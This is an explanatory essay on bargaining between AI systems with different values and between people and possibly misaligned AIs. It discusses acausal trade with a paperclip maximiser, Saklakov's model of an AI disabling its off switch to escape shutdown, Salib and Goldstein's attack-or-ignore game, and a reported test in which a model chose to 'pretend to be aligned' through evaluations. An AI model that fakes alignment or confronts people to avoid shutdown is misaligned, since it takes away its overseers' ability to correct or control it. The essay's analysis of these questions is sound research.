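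Dai argues that developers often want a safe AI to remain competitive with less safe ones, and that the ability to make deals is probably an important part of being competitive. A corrigible AI may therefore be at a disadvantage if its rivals can merge with one another and it can't join them. Giving up corrigibility would remove this disadvantage, but then nobody could repair the joint AI if its account of human values turned out to be wrong.

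## When turning the other agent off costs nothing

If the human-values agent can turn the paperclip maximiser off without losing anything, Y is zero. Any share the agent gave up would be larger than that, so it should concede nothing, as the participant who favoured merging said in 2017.

There may still be reasons to share. The two agents might have agreed to share before either knew which of them would be strong, and some people think a decent agent would give a harmless rival something anyway.

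### A coin toss between two AIs

*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which a computer scientist called Alice has two files, each of which would start a superintelligent AI. One AI has human values and the other is a paperclip maximiser, but they reason in exactly the same way. Alice tosses a coin to choose between them and, as a result, starts the AI with human values. Some years later, this AI learns about the coin toss and the other file. Should it make paperclips for the sake of the other AI, which never ran?

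One commenter imagined that the AI would fill vaults with paperclips wherever it had spare aluminium, because the maximiser would have preserved partly self-governing cities of people among its mountains of paperclips if it had won.

Another commenter suggested that whichever AI wins should use 60% of the universe for paperclips and leave 40% to humanity. Suppose the whole universe is worth 1 to either side, the human side values a share at its square root, and the maximiser values a share linearly. Before the coin lands, their expected values are as follows.

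| | Human side | Paperclip side |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% always goes to paperclips | 0.63 | 0.6 |

Because the human side is risk-averse, both sides gain even though people get less than half of the universe. Any paperclip share between 50% and 75% would suit both, and Nash's rule would give about 63%.

The trade depends on the human side's risk aversion. If the human side also valued resources linearly, any average gain for one side would be a loss for the other, so no division could benefit both. Forethought's argument that human values may be close to linear on a cosmic scale therefore counts against conceding anything close to 60 of the 100 units.

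The share also depends on the odds before the toss. If the human side had started with an 80% chance of winning, it would have conceded at most 36%, and the maximiser would have accepted anything above 20%. With a 99% chance, the range would have been only about 1% to 2%.

A human-values agent that has won without a coin toss faces an awkward choice of the date from which to judge the odds. Ten years before its victory, a maximiser might have seemed as likely to win as the agent. A week before, the maximiser's chance might have been 1%. Judging from the earlier date suggests conceding more than half of everything, while judging from the later one suggests conceding a hundredth, and neither date is obviously right.

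### After the coin has landed

The winning AI already has the whole universe by the time it learns about the coin. Giving 60% of the universe to paperclips would reduce the value of what the AI has from 1 to 0.63, and the AI would get nothing in return.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Nothing the AI does now can affect how the maximiser would have behaved if the coin had landed tails, so the AI should keep everything. A causal agent would have willingly signed a binding contract to share before the toss, since signing would have changed what happened afterwards, but neither AI was running then and nobody signed one.

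Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Before the toss, a policy of sharing was worth 0.63 to the human side and a policy of keeping everything was worth 0.5. The AI should therefore pay, even though it knows that it has won. A commenter in the Mad Scientist discussion put this cautiously, saying that updateless theories "may say yes" while causal and evidential ones would say no. (Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. An AI that already knows the coin landed heads has no use for evidence about what a victorious maximiser would do.)

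Dai and DiGiovanni disagreed about such policies in the comments on a post by Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. DiGiovanni said he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to stick to a policy that no longer serves his goals. Dai found it puzzling that someone with this view would ever want to bind their later self, since the later self knows more about which world is real.

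DiGiovanni's answer referred to a well-known puzzle about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take the traveller to town only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. While stranded, the traveller wants to be someone who will pay, but once they are at the cash machine, paying is a pure loss. DiGiovanni sees nothing odd in this, because what the traveller has learned has changed their incentives. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

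Unlike the traveller at the cash machine, who has already had a ride to town, the AI in Alice's problem has received nothing. It would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way, so its case for sharing resources is harder to accept, unless a world where that happened also exists. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss that depended on a quantum event would have produced two branches of reality, and in the other branch the maximiser would now be deciding what to do with real people. One commenter thought the answer depended on how much the AI valued human lives in other branches. An AI that cared about them could also have an evidential reason to share, since the maximiser reasons the same way and would probably make the same choice.

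### What each agent must know about the other

The commenter who suggested the 60% share required only that each AI know the other's source code. Each AI then keeps its side of the deal if it can prove, in fewer than a million steps, that the human-values AI keeps its side if and only if the maximiser does.

If both programs contain this rule, an AI that reads them can see that both act on the same condition, so either both will share or neither will. This is the statement S, so both AIs find a proof of it and share. The commenter cites a version of Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, to show that the method works. If the maximiser's program contains a different rule and would have kept everything, there is no proof of S, and the human-values AI keeps everything too.

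Checking whether the maximiser would have shared is unusually easy in Alice's problem. If she kept the unused file, the winning AI can read it, and the maximiser has had no chance to disguise itself because it has never run. A maximiser that was already running and about to lose would have good reason to claim that it would have shared if it had won.

The human-values agent's decision to share has to depend on what this particular maximiser would really have done if it had won, not just on an estimate of its honesty. With a 40% share at stake, the human side gains on average if there is more than a 58% chance that a victorious maximiser would share. Suppose the agent thinks the chance is 70% and shares on that basis. A maximiser that could foresee this would do best to keep everything if it won, because it would still get its 60% if it lost.

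Nor does the deal require the agent to leave the maximiser running, since the winner can make the paperclips itself.

### Whether such trades would help people

The same reasoning might seem to protect humanity from a maximiser that has already won. The maximiser could destroy people without losing anything, but it might leave them something because an agent with human values would have left something for paperclips if it had won.

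Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that people who expect this have misunderstood updateless theories and their relatives. A maximiser with such a theory cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips. If people built it without knowing what it would do, it gains nothing by sparing them. To make a trade, they would have had to examine the AI before starting it, and start it only if it was going to give them something in return. Soares argues that anyone who understood an AI that well could probably build one with human values, and would not need to bargain.

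People in branches of reality where humanity built a friendly AI might still be able to give the maximiser resources in exchange for sparing people in branches where humanity failed. Soares had several doubts about this, which Matolcsi tried to answer.

The fortunate branches may be extremely rare. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance need not think that it succeeds in 20% of branches. Someone who doesn't know whether the trillionth digit of π is even may give it a 50% chance, but the digit is the same in every branch. Soares suspects the outcome is already almost settled, one way or the other. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, it happens in one branch in 2<sup>75</sup>. A maximiser with linear value would then want about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets for each one it gave up, and Soares thinks the survivors could hardly offer enough for a single star.

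Survivors would also have to guess what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. They might also prefer to keep their resources for themselves. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make the trade a bad one even if it wasted nothing.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's proposal requires very little of the maximiser. A successful human civilisation would run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and watch what an AI did if it took over one of these simulated worlds. The AI would get ten real planets if it left the people on Earth in peace and rewrote itself so that it could never harm them. It would have to do this before it became clever enough to work out whether its world was a simulation. An AI that refused would at best get a server to run on.

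An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. A maximiser that values each additional planet equally should therefore spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is greater than one in eleven.

This deals with some of the objections. The civilisation can see what each simulated AI wants, or let it use the planets as it likes, so it doesn't have to guess whether the AI wants paperclips or obelisks. It also isn't making the kind of threat that a careful agent would ignore, since the AI loses nothing it would have had without the simulation. And the resources need not come from humanity as a whole. Matolcsi says he would give some of his own and expects some other people would too.

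Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter on the post, replied that the maximiser could run simulations too. A victorious maximiser could simulate young AIs that were free to take everything, so that its younger self would have been confident of doing the same without consequences. If humanity's chance of winning was tiny, the maximiser would need relatively few simulations to offset humanity's simulations. Matolcsi answered that giving up planets is a bigger sacrifice than the computing. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas a maximiser with linear value would not give up more than one planet to keep one.

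Several commenters thought the simulations were a distraction from a simpler trade between branches. On that view, the trade depends on how much the survivors give up in total and how likely they were to exist, not on the number of simulations. If humanity wins in one branch in a million, the survivors must give up about a million planets for each Earth they save, which is still a minute part of the reachable universe. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would be enough to keep people from being killed. He thought the deal would still require fairly few resources even if evolved species controlled only a thousandth of the total.

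So the argument is largely about whether the chance is one in a million or one in 2<sup>75</sup>. Matolcsi and Greenblatt pointed out that the smaller figure is hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Greenblatt suggested that the chance of an AI takeover might be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on small quantum events decades ago, so a few such events must be able to change humanity's prospects by vastly more than one part in 2<sup>75</sup>.

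Soares agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough if they happened fifty years before the crisis. His figure was meant for people already watching the machines approach. The further back the branches divide, the better the odds that some succeed, but the survivors then have many more doomed worlds to help and are less likely to see the victims as versions of themselves. Soares compared people who take credit for such a rescue to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says he would have done the same.

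The two later discussed a bet on the question. While working out its terms, Soares conceded that an AI should generally accept the trade if the simulations were convincing enough. He still thought that the offer would have to come from somebody else's generosity and that people who had built a hostile AI would have no claim on it.

### Whether the winner would pay

All of this assumes that a human-values agent would still give the paperclip maximiser planets after winning. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he expects to care less later. Today he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice to prevent it. A million years after a happy ending, with his friends safe, he might think instead about the people who could have lived on the ten planets he gave up for paperclips.

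Dai doubted that such a commitment could bind anyone. He compared it to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, and asked why the adult should keep the vow. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. Dai thought that even this fraction might seem large to future utilitarians. People today benefit less and less from extra money partly because they run out of good ways to use it, but utilitarians would find each additional planet as useful as the last.

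Matolcsi accepts that his trade is bad for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. It saves one planet for people and gives up ten others. It appeals to those who care especially about the survival of the people alive today, which takes very few resources to secure.

A human-values agent that can turn the maximiser off without losing anything is in the survivors' position. If it shares this special concern and thinks that other branches are real, it has some reason to set aside a hundred-millionth of its stock, or a millionth of a unit out of 100, for maximisers that would spare people elsewhere. It has much weaker reason to concede 60 units, because that would require it to have steeply diminishing returns on a cosmic scale, follow an updateless policy after it has won, and be able to prove that its rival would have done the same.

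### Being nicer than a paperclip maximiser

The ethical argument does not depend on other worlds. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the idea that people and paperclip maximisers differ only in what they want to fill the universe with. Someone who wanted to fill it with the most efficient form of pleasure would also have a use for the atoms in human bodies. But most people would not kill everyone in an alien civilisation just because they had woken up there and could get away with it.

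Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. He thinks people should try to be the sort of agents that aliens would not be afraid to learn they were about to create. Such agents don't kill or enslave others, and they help others on their own terms when they would have to give up little to do so, but they don't have to adopt others' goals. Carlsmith rejects the view that morality consists only of satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because of what it implies about paperclip maximisers and sadists.

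Carlsmith's main example is a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, but they spend their money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. In a liberal society, this is their own business, just as collecting stamps or listening to noise music would be. A neighbour who wishes they enjoyed something better has no right to take over their gardens, even if doing so would be easy. He extends this to a whole civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers in which nobody suffers. A powerful visitor who preferred fun to paperclips should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps find another planet.

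If the human-values agent thinks it wrong to destroy a harmless rival, it loses something by its own standards when it does so, even if shutdown uses no resources. The advice to turn a rival off in all such cases ignores that loss. Suppose the agent considers it as bad as losing 2 units of resources. Y is then 2 instead of zero, and the agent should concede up to 2 units to avoid destroying the rival. The comparison between Y and s still works, but someone has to decide how many units the wrong is equivalent to.

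The maximiser is much less innocent than the sect. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that kills people and takes their property from one that follows the rules but wants to use resources differently. He accepts that people may use force against the first kind in self-defence. A paperclip maximiser that would turn people into paperclips if it could is peaceful only because it is weak. The agent can safely give it a small reserve only by guarding it, and the guards count towards s. If they used 3 units, the agent would do better to turn the maximiser off, even if it regretted doing so as much as losing 2 units.

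It is also unclear what kindness to a paperclip maximiser would involve. Rules against killing make sense for people because people usually want to live, but a maximiser would trade its life for enough paperclips. By its values, the kindest treatment might be to turn it off and leave a large heap of paperclips.

### Spending resources on nothing of worth

The obvious objection to sharing is that any resources given to the maximiser are taken from people, and the paperclips made from them are worthless to anyone else. Tolerating a neighbour's hobby at least makes the neighbour happy, but if the maximiser is an unconscious machine, nobody enjoys the paperclips and the human-values agent's kindness benefits nobody.

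Carlsmith is unusually willing to extend tolerance to AIs that may not be conscious. He doubts that present ideas of consciousness are clear enough to carry so much moral weight. Aliens with their own idea of which minds matter might find that human brains lack a feature it requires, and conclude that people don't count. He also notes that much of the ethics of tolerance grew out of the need for agents with different aims to cooperate, which they can do whether or not they are conscious. But this second argument is weaker when one side can turn the other off at no loss to itself and has nothing to gain from its cooperation. The remaining case for tolerance is mainly one of caution, which supports a small concession more readily than a large one.

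In a later version of Carlsmith's example, the sect becomes richer and more powerful than everyone else combined, entirely by honest means. Other people keep their rights and have ample room to live as they like, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith regards this as "a catastrophic waste of potential", though a very different kind of wrong from murder. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to being invaded. An agent with human values may therefore compete hard for unclaimed galaxies while respecting what its rival already holds.

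How much the objection matters depends on the size of the concession and on how the agent values resources. Giving up 1 unit out of 100 reduces the value of the agent's holding by only half a per cent if it values resources by their square root, but by 1 per cent if its value is linear. On a cosmic scale, that 1 per cent could mean an enormous number of lives.

Carlsmith also warns that tolerance alone doesn't guarantee a good future. Everyone could respect property and obey the law in a world without love, joy or even consciousness. To prevent that, agents that care about such things must keep enough power to protect them. An agent with human values that gave 2 units to each of fifty harmless maximisers would have nothing left for people.

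## When people, not an AI, face the choice

People deciding whether to switch off an AI with different goals can, like the human-values agent, weigh what the attempt would destroy against what they would otherwise have to concede. But they know less about their rival, find it harder to make binding commitments, and may later lose the power to switch it off.

An AI's behaviour can be a poor guide to its goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a test in which the company Anthropic deliberately gave a version of its AI model Claude unwanted goals. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation. Even a full description of an AI's goals might not be enough to tell people whether it would rebel. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, points out that working out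 whether an AI would gain by rebelling could take an impractical amount of computing.

People can't easily make binding promises to an AI because the law treats it as its owner's property. The owner can delete it, keep whatever it earns and break any agreement with it. Two AIs might overcome their distrust by building a joint successor, but people can't rewrite themselves to make a promise binding.

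An AI that people can easily switch off this year may be able to resist next year. If its strength is about to rise sharply, people have the same reason to attack early that any declining power has against a rising rival, and the AI has a reason to expect an attack.

The people who can shut an AI down may also bear little of the risk. Salib and Goldstein note that a company gains by swapping an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its own for one whose goals overlap 80%, while the first AI's retaliation could harm everybody. Suppose an attempted shutdown would destroy 20 of humanity's 100 units of value, and only 1 of those 20 belongs to the company. If a better AI is worth 2 units to the company, it will attempt the shutdown.

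### A model of confrontation

Saklakov looks at the decision from the AI's side. The AI earns a reward r in each period that it runs. In each period, people may also shut it down, with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead confront them, which means permanently removing their power to shut it down, perhaps by disabling the off switch or by force. Confrontation uses up one period and a further C of reward, but it always succeeds, and the AI then earns r in every later period.

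How much the AI cares about the future depends on its *discount factor*, γ. If γ is 0.99, it values each period's reward 1% less than the reward of the period before. Complying and confronting are then worth

$$V_{\text{comply}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{confront}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With r set to 1, the AI does better by confronting people if C is below

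$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

When γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, C* is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown. A less patient AI would give up less, and at the same risk, one with a discount factor below about 0.91 would comply even if C were zero.

Saklakov works through six cases. The last column shows how much more the AI gets from confronting than from complying.

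| Discount factor | Risk of shutdown each period | C | Does confronting pay? | Gain from confronting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | Yes | 47.8 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | No | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | Yes | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | No | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | No | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | No | −0.33 |

Saklakov calls the last case roughly indifferent, although the AI would lose a quarter of what it gets from complying.

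The paper concludes that a capable AI with a long enough horizon will confront people unless its values or outside institutions give it a strong reason not to. This conclusion rests partly on a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) that, in a broad class of decision problems, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. But an AI may want to avoid shutdown without being willing to fight over it. In four of the six cases above, an AI with an ordinary goal does better by complying.

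Saklakov then adds people, who choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, people foresee this and shut it down, so Saklakov finds no stable peace. If it would lose by confronting them, peace is possible.

### Adding a bargain to the model

Neither side in this game can make an offer, so the choice is between the present arrangement and a fight. Fearon thought that comparing these two was not enough to explain a war.

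Assuming that a takeover always succeeds limits what people could get from a bargain, but it doesn't rule one out. This is the simplest paperclip case with the sides reversed, so if a war would destroy 20 of 100 units, people could keep up to 20 under a deal.

An AI that might fail has less reason to fight. If failure means shutdown, the AI in the first row of the table must have about a 52% chance of success to do better by confronting people. If C is 20 instead of 1, it needs about 71%.

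People could also offer to stop threatening the AI, which would make p zero. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, complying would then be worth 100 and confronting would be worth 99 − C, so the AI would comply however small C is. This undermines the claim that there is no stable peace. Saklakov describes trust as letting the AI run without intervening, but calculates the AI's incentives as if the risk of shutdown remained. If trust removed that risk, trusting and cooperating would be best for both sides.

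The difficulty is getting the AI to believe the promise. If C is 1, the AI complies only if it thinks the risk of shutdown is below about 0.02% a period. If C is 20, the limit rises to about 0.27%. Saklakov suggests that international agreements and jointly monitored off switches could help keep the risk low. Making a takeover harder would also help, because the AI would then accept a less reliable promise.

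A promise of safety may still not satisfy a paperclip maximiser. Saklakov's AI earns the same reward before and after it breaks free, so it gains only security, but a maximiser could also take people's metal. With no risk of shutdown and C at 1, it would do better by confronting people if that raised its income by just over 2%. With C at 20, its income would have to rise by about 21%. To avoid a confrontation in these cases, people would have to concede resources as well as leave the AI running.

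So the model supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A patient AI has a strong reason to fight if it is sure to win, faces a lasting threat of shutdown and has nothing to gain from an agreement. Whether confrontation is the default depends on how often all three conditions hold.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs of moderate power, which could defeat people but would run a serious risk by trying. In their basic game, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Switching off or retraining the AI counts as an attack, because it stops the AI from pursuing its goal. The table gives the payoff to people first.

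| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A side that is attacked gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. A side that is left alone gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard game in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

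The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that attacks destroy some of what exists and two destroy more than one, and that it is better to attack than to be caught defending. These assumptions alone don't produce a prisoner's dilemma. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, leaving a peaceful rival alone would be better, and peace would be stable as long as each side expected it. They acknowledge that other games might fit, but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

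Peace would leave the two sides 4,000 points better off in total, so both could gain from a deal. But Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract not to attack would be worthless, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, there would be no court left to enforce it. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it either, since it already expects to be deleted.

They also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting their owners make them work. If people exploit an AI on these terms and it obeys, people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

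This peace is fragile. It lasts only if people give up between 1,000 and 2,000 of the 5,000 they could otherwise take. If they give up less, the AI will attack, and if they have to give up more, they would do better to leave the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead, the upper limit would fall to 999, which is too little to stop the AI from attacking, so no amount would work. Protection also takes something from people without giving them anything new, so an AI may expect them to withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. Leaving the AI alone instead of exploiting it wouldn't make the arrangement safer, because the AI could then get 5,000 by attacking.

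### Contracts and property

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goal. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from seizing the payment, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

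These agreements are small enough for a court to enforce, unlike a promise not to go to war. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 point and a buyer values them at 6. If the buyer pays a price worth 3, each side ends up with 3. Without a court, each would do better to end up with both the goods and the money. Both expect this, so they don't trade. When a court enforces the deal, neither side gains by cheating, so they can trade.

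An attack is worth 5,000 points and a single trade only 3, but an attack ends all trade. If the two sides keep trading instead, each has earned 5,001 points after 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would do better to respect the contracts than to attack, provided there is no known last trade. If both sides knew which trade was the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it, so the other would have a reason to attack earlier still.

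Mutual attack remains stable even when future trade is worth more than 5,000 points, so peace still isn't safe. A side that trades gets nothing if the other attacks. If future trade is worth 5,001 points, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will do the same. At 6,000 points it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%. Salib and Goldstein accept that both outcomes remain stable, and argue that the law would help by showing each side that the other expects peace. On these figures, most of the confidence each side needs would have to come from the law until the gains from trade were well above what an attack could bring.

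Their calculation ignores discounting, which they say would generally only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 300 points. For the series to reach 5,000, the discount factor per trade must be above 0.9994. That may be realistic if people and AIs make billions of trades in quick succession. Patience favours peace here because the future contains more trade, but it favours confrontation in Saklakov's model, where the future contains a risk of shutdown.

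A more serious weakness is that the winner of a war gets 5,000 points once, while trade goes on producing value, even though a victorious AI would keep producing too. Suppose people and an AI each have an income of 50 units a period and gain another 10 each from trade. A war would end the trade, permanently destroy a fifth of their original combined income of 100, and leave the winner with the other 80. If the AI has an even chance of winning, it expects 40 units a period from war and prefers the 60 it already has. With a 90% chance it expects 72, so the trade no longer keeps it peaceful.

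A new division could still prevent the war. The two sides have 120 units between them while they trade, so people could give the AI 72 and keep 48. Without trade, people could have kept only 28. But they would have to revise the terms as the AI grew stronger, and it might not wait.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could have reason to trade with people even if they became better than people at everything, because trade depends on what each side gives up to do a job. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would take time in which she could earn $500.

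In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use every chip for its goal. People don't need chips to live, but they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

People who have to trade with a paperclip maximiser are in a weak position, because it has a use for all the energy and metal they consume. It might hire people for a while, but it would do better without them once it could build machines that did the same work with fewer resources. If it foresaw this, people's labour would protect them only while an early attack was too risky.

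Another objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich enough to buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that a stronger AI will still prefer peace unless it can win quickly, with little loss and little risk, and before people can destroy what it wants to capture. They would also withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and unsupervised copying, and would let an AI keep its other rights only if it did not build up the means to harm people. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

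Owning property gives an AI more to lose, but this deters it only if people can detect what it does. A maximiser that could secretly sabotage a rival's mine might do so even if it had a bank account, as long as the chance of discovery was low. It couldn't easily sell a promise not to sabotage the mine, since the offer would put everyone on guard.

Salib and Goldstein think the law matters even if both sides would gain from trade, because a company is unlikely to give an outdated AI its own bank account unless the law requires it, and judges won't enforce contracts that the law doesn't recognise. They also don't think AIs would need votes to protect their property. Foreign companies can't vote, but few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the government would lose the benefits of their business.

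Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade promotes peace comes from people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Trade may promote peace partly by making people think better of one another, which wouldn't happen with a maximiser. Salib and Goldstein don't test a deal with an AI, so the case for their proposal rests on these comparisons and on the game.

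### Paying an AI after switching it off

In Saklakov's model, an AI loses everything when people shut it down. People could keep the ability to shut it down but reduce its loss by promising it something it values afterwards. For example, they might promise a paperclip maximiser that, if they ever turned it off, a factory would go on making paperclips at some fraction of its old rate.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown each period, about half the value of the AI's future comes before shutdown and half after. If C is 40, a factory running at 18% of the old rate is enough to make compliance the better choice. If C is 20, the rate has to be 58%, and if C is 1, it has to be 96%. An AI that doubts the promise needs a higher rate. If C is 20, even the full rate is enough only if the AI thinks the promise is at least 58% likely to hold.

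Getting an AI to admit that its goals differ from people's would take a larger offer, because the admission gives its owner an immediate reason to replace it. If the owner shuts it down at once, the factory has to run at 79% of the old rate when C is 20. When C is so high that confronting people isn't worthwhile anyway, about half the old rate is enough, since the AI only has to do as well as it would by keeping quiet.

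Property rights could make such a promise easier to believe. An AI could put what it earns into a fund, with human trustees whose pay depended on keeping the factory running. The objection to a contract against war doesn't apply here, because payment is due only if people win, in which case the courts would still exist. The AI would have to judge whether those courts would rule in its favour once it could no longer do anything for anyone.
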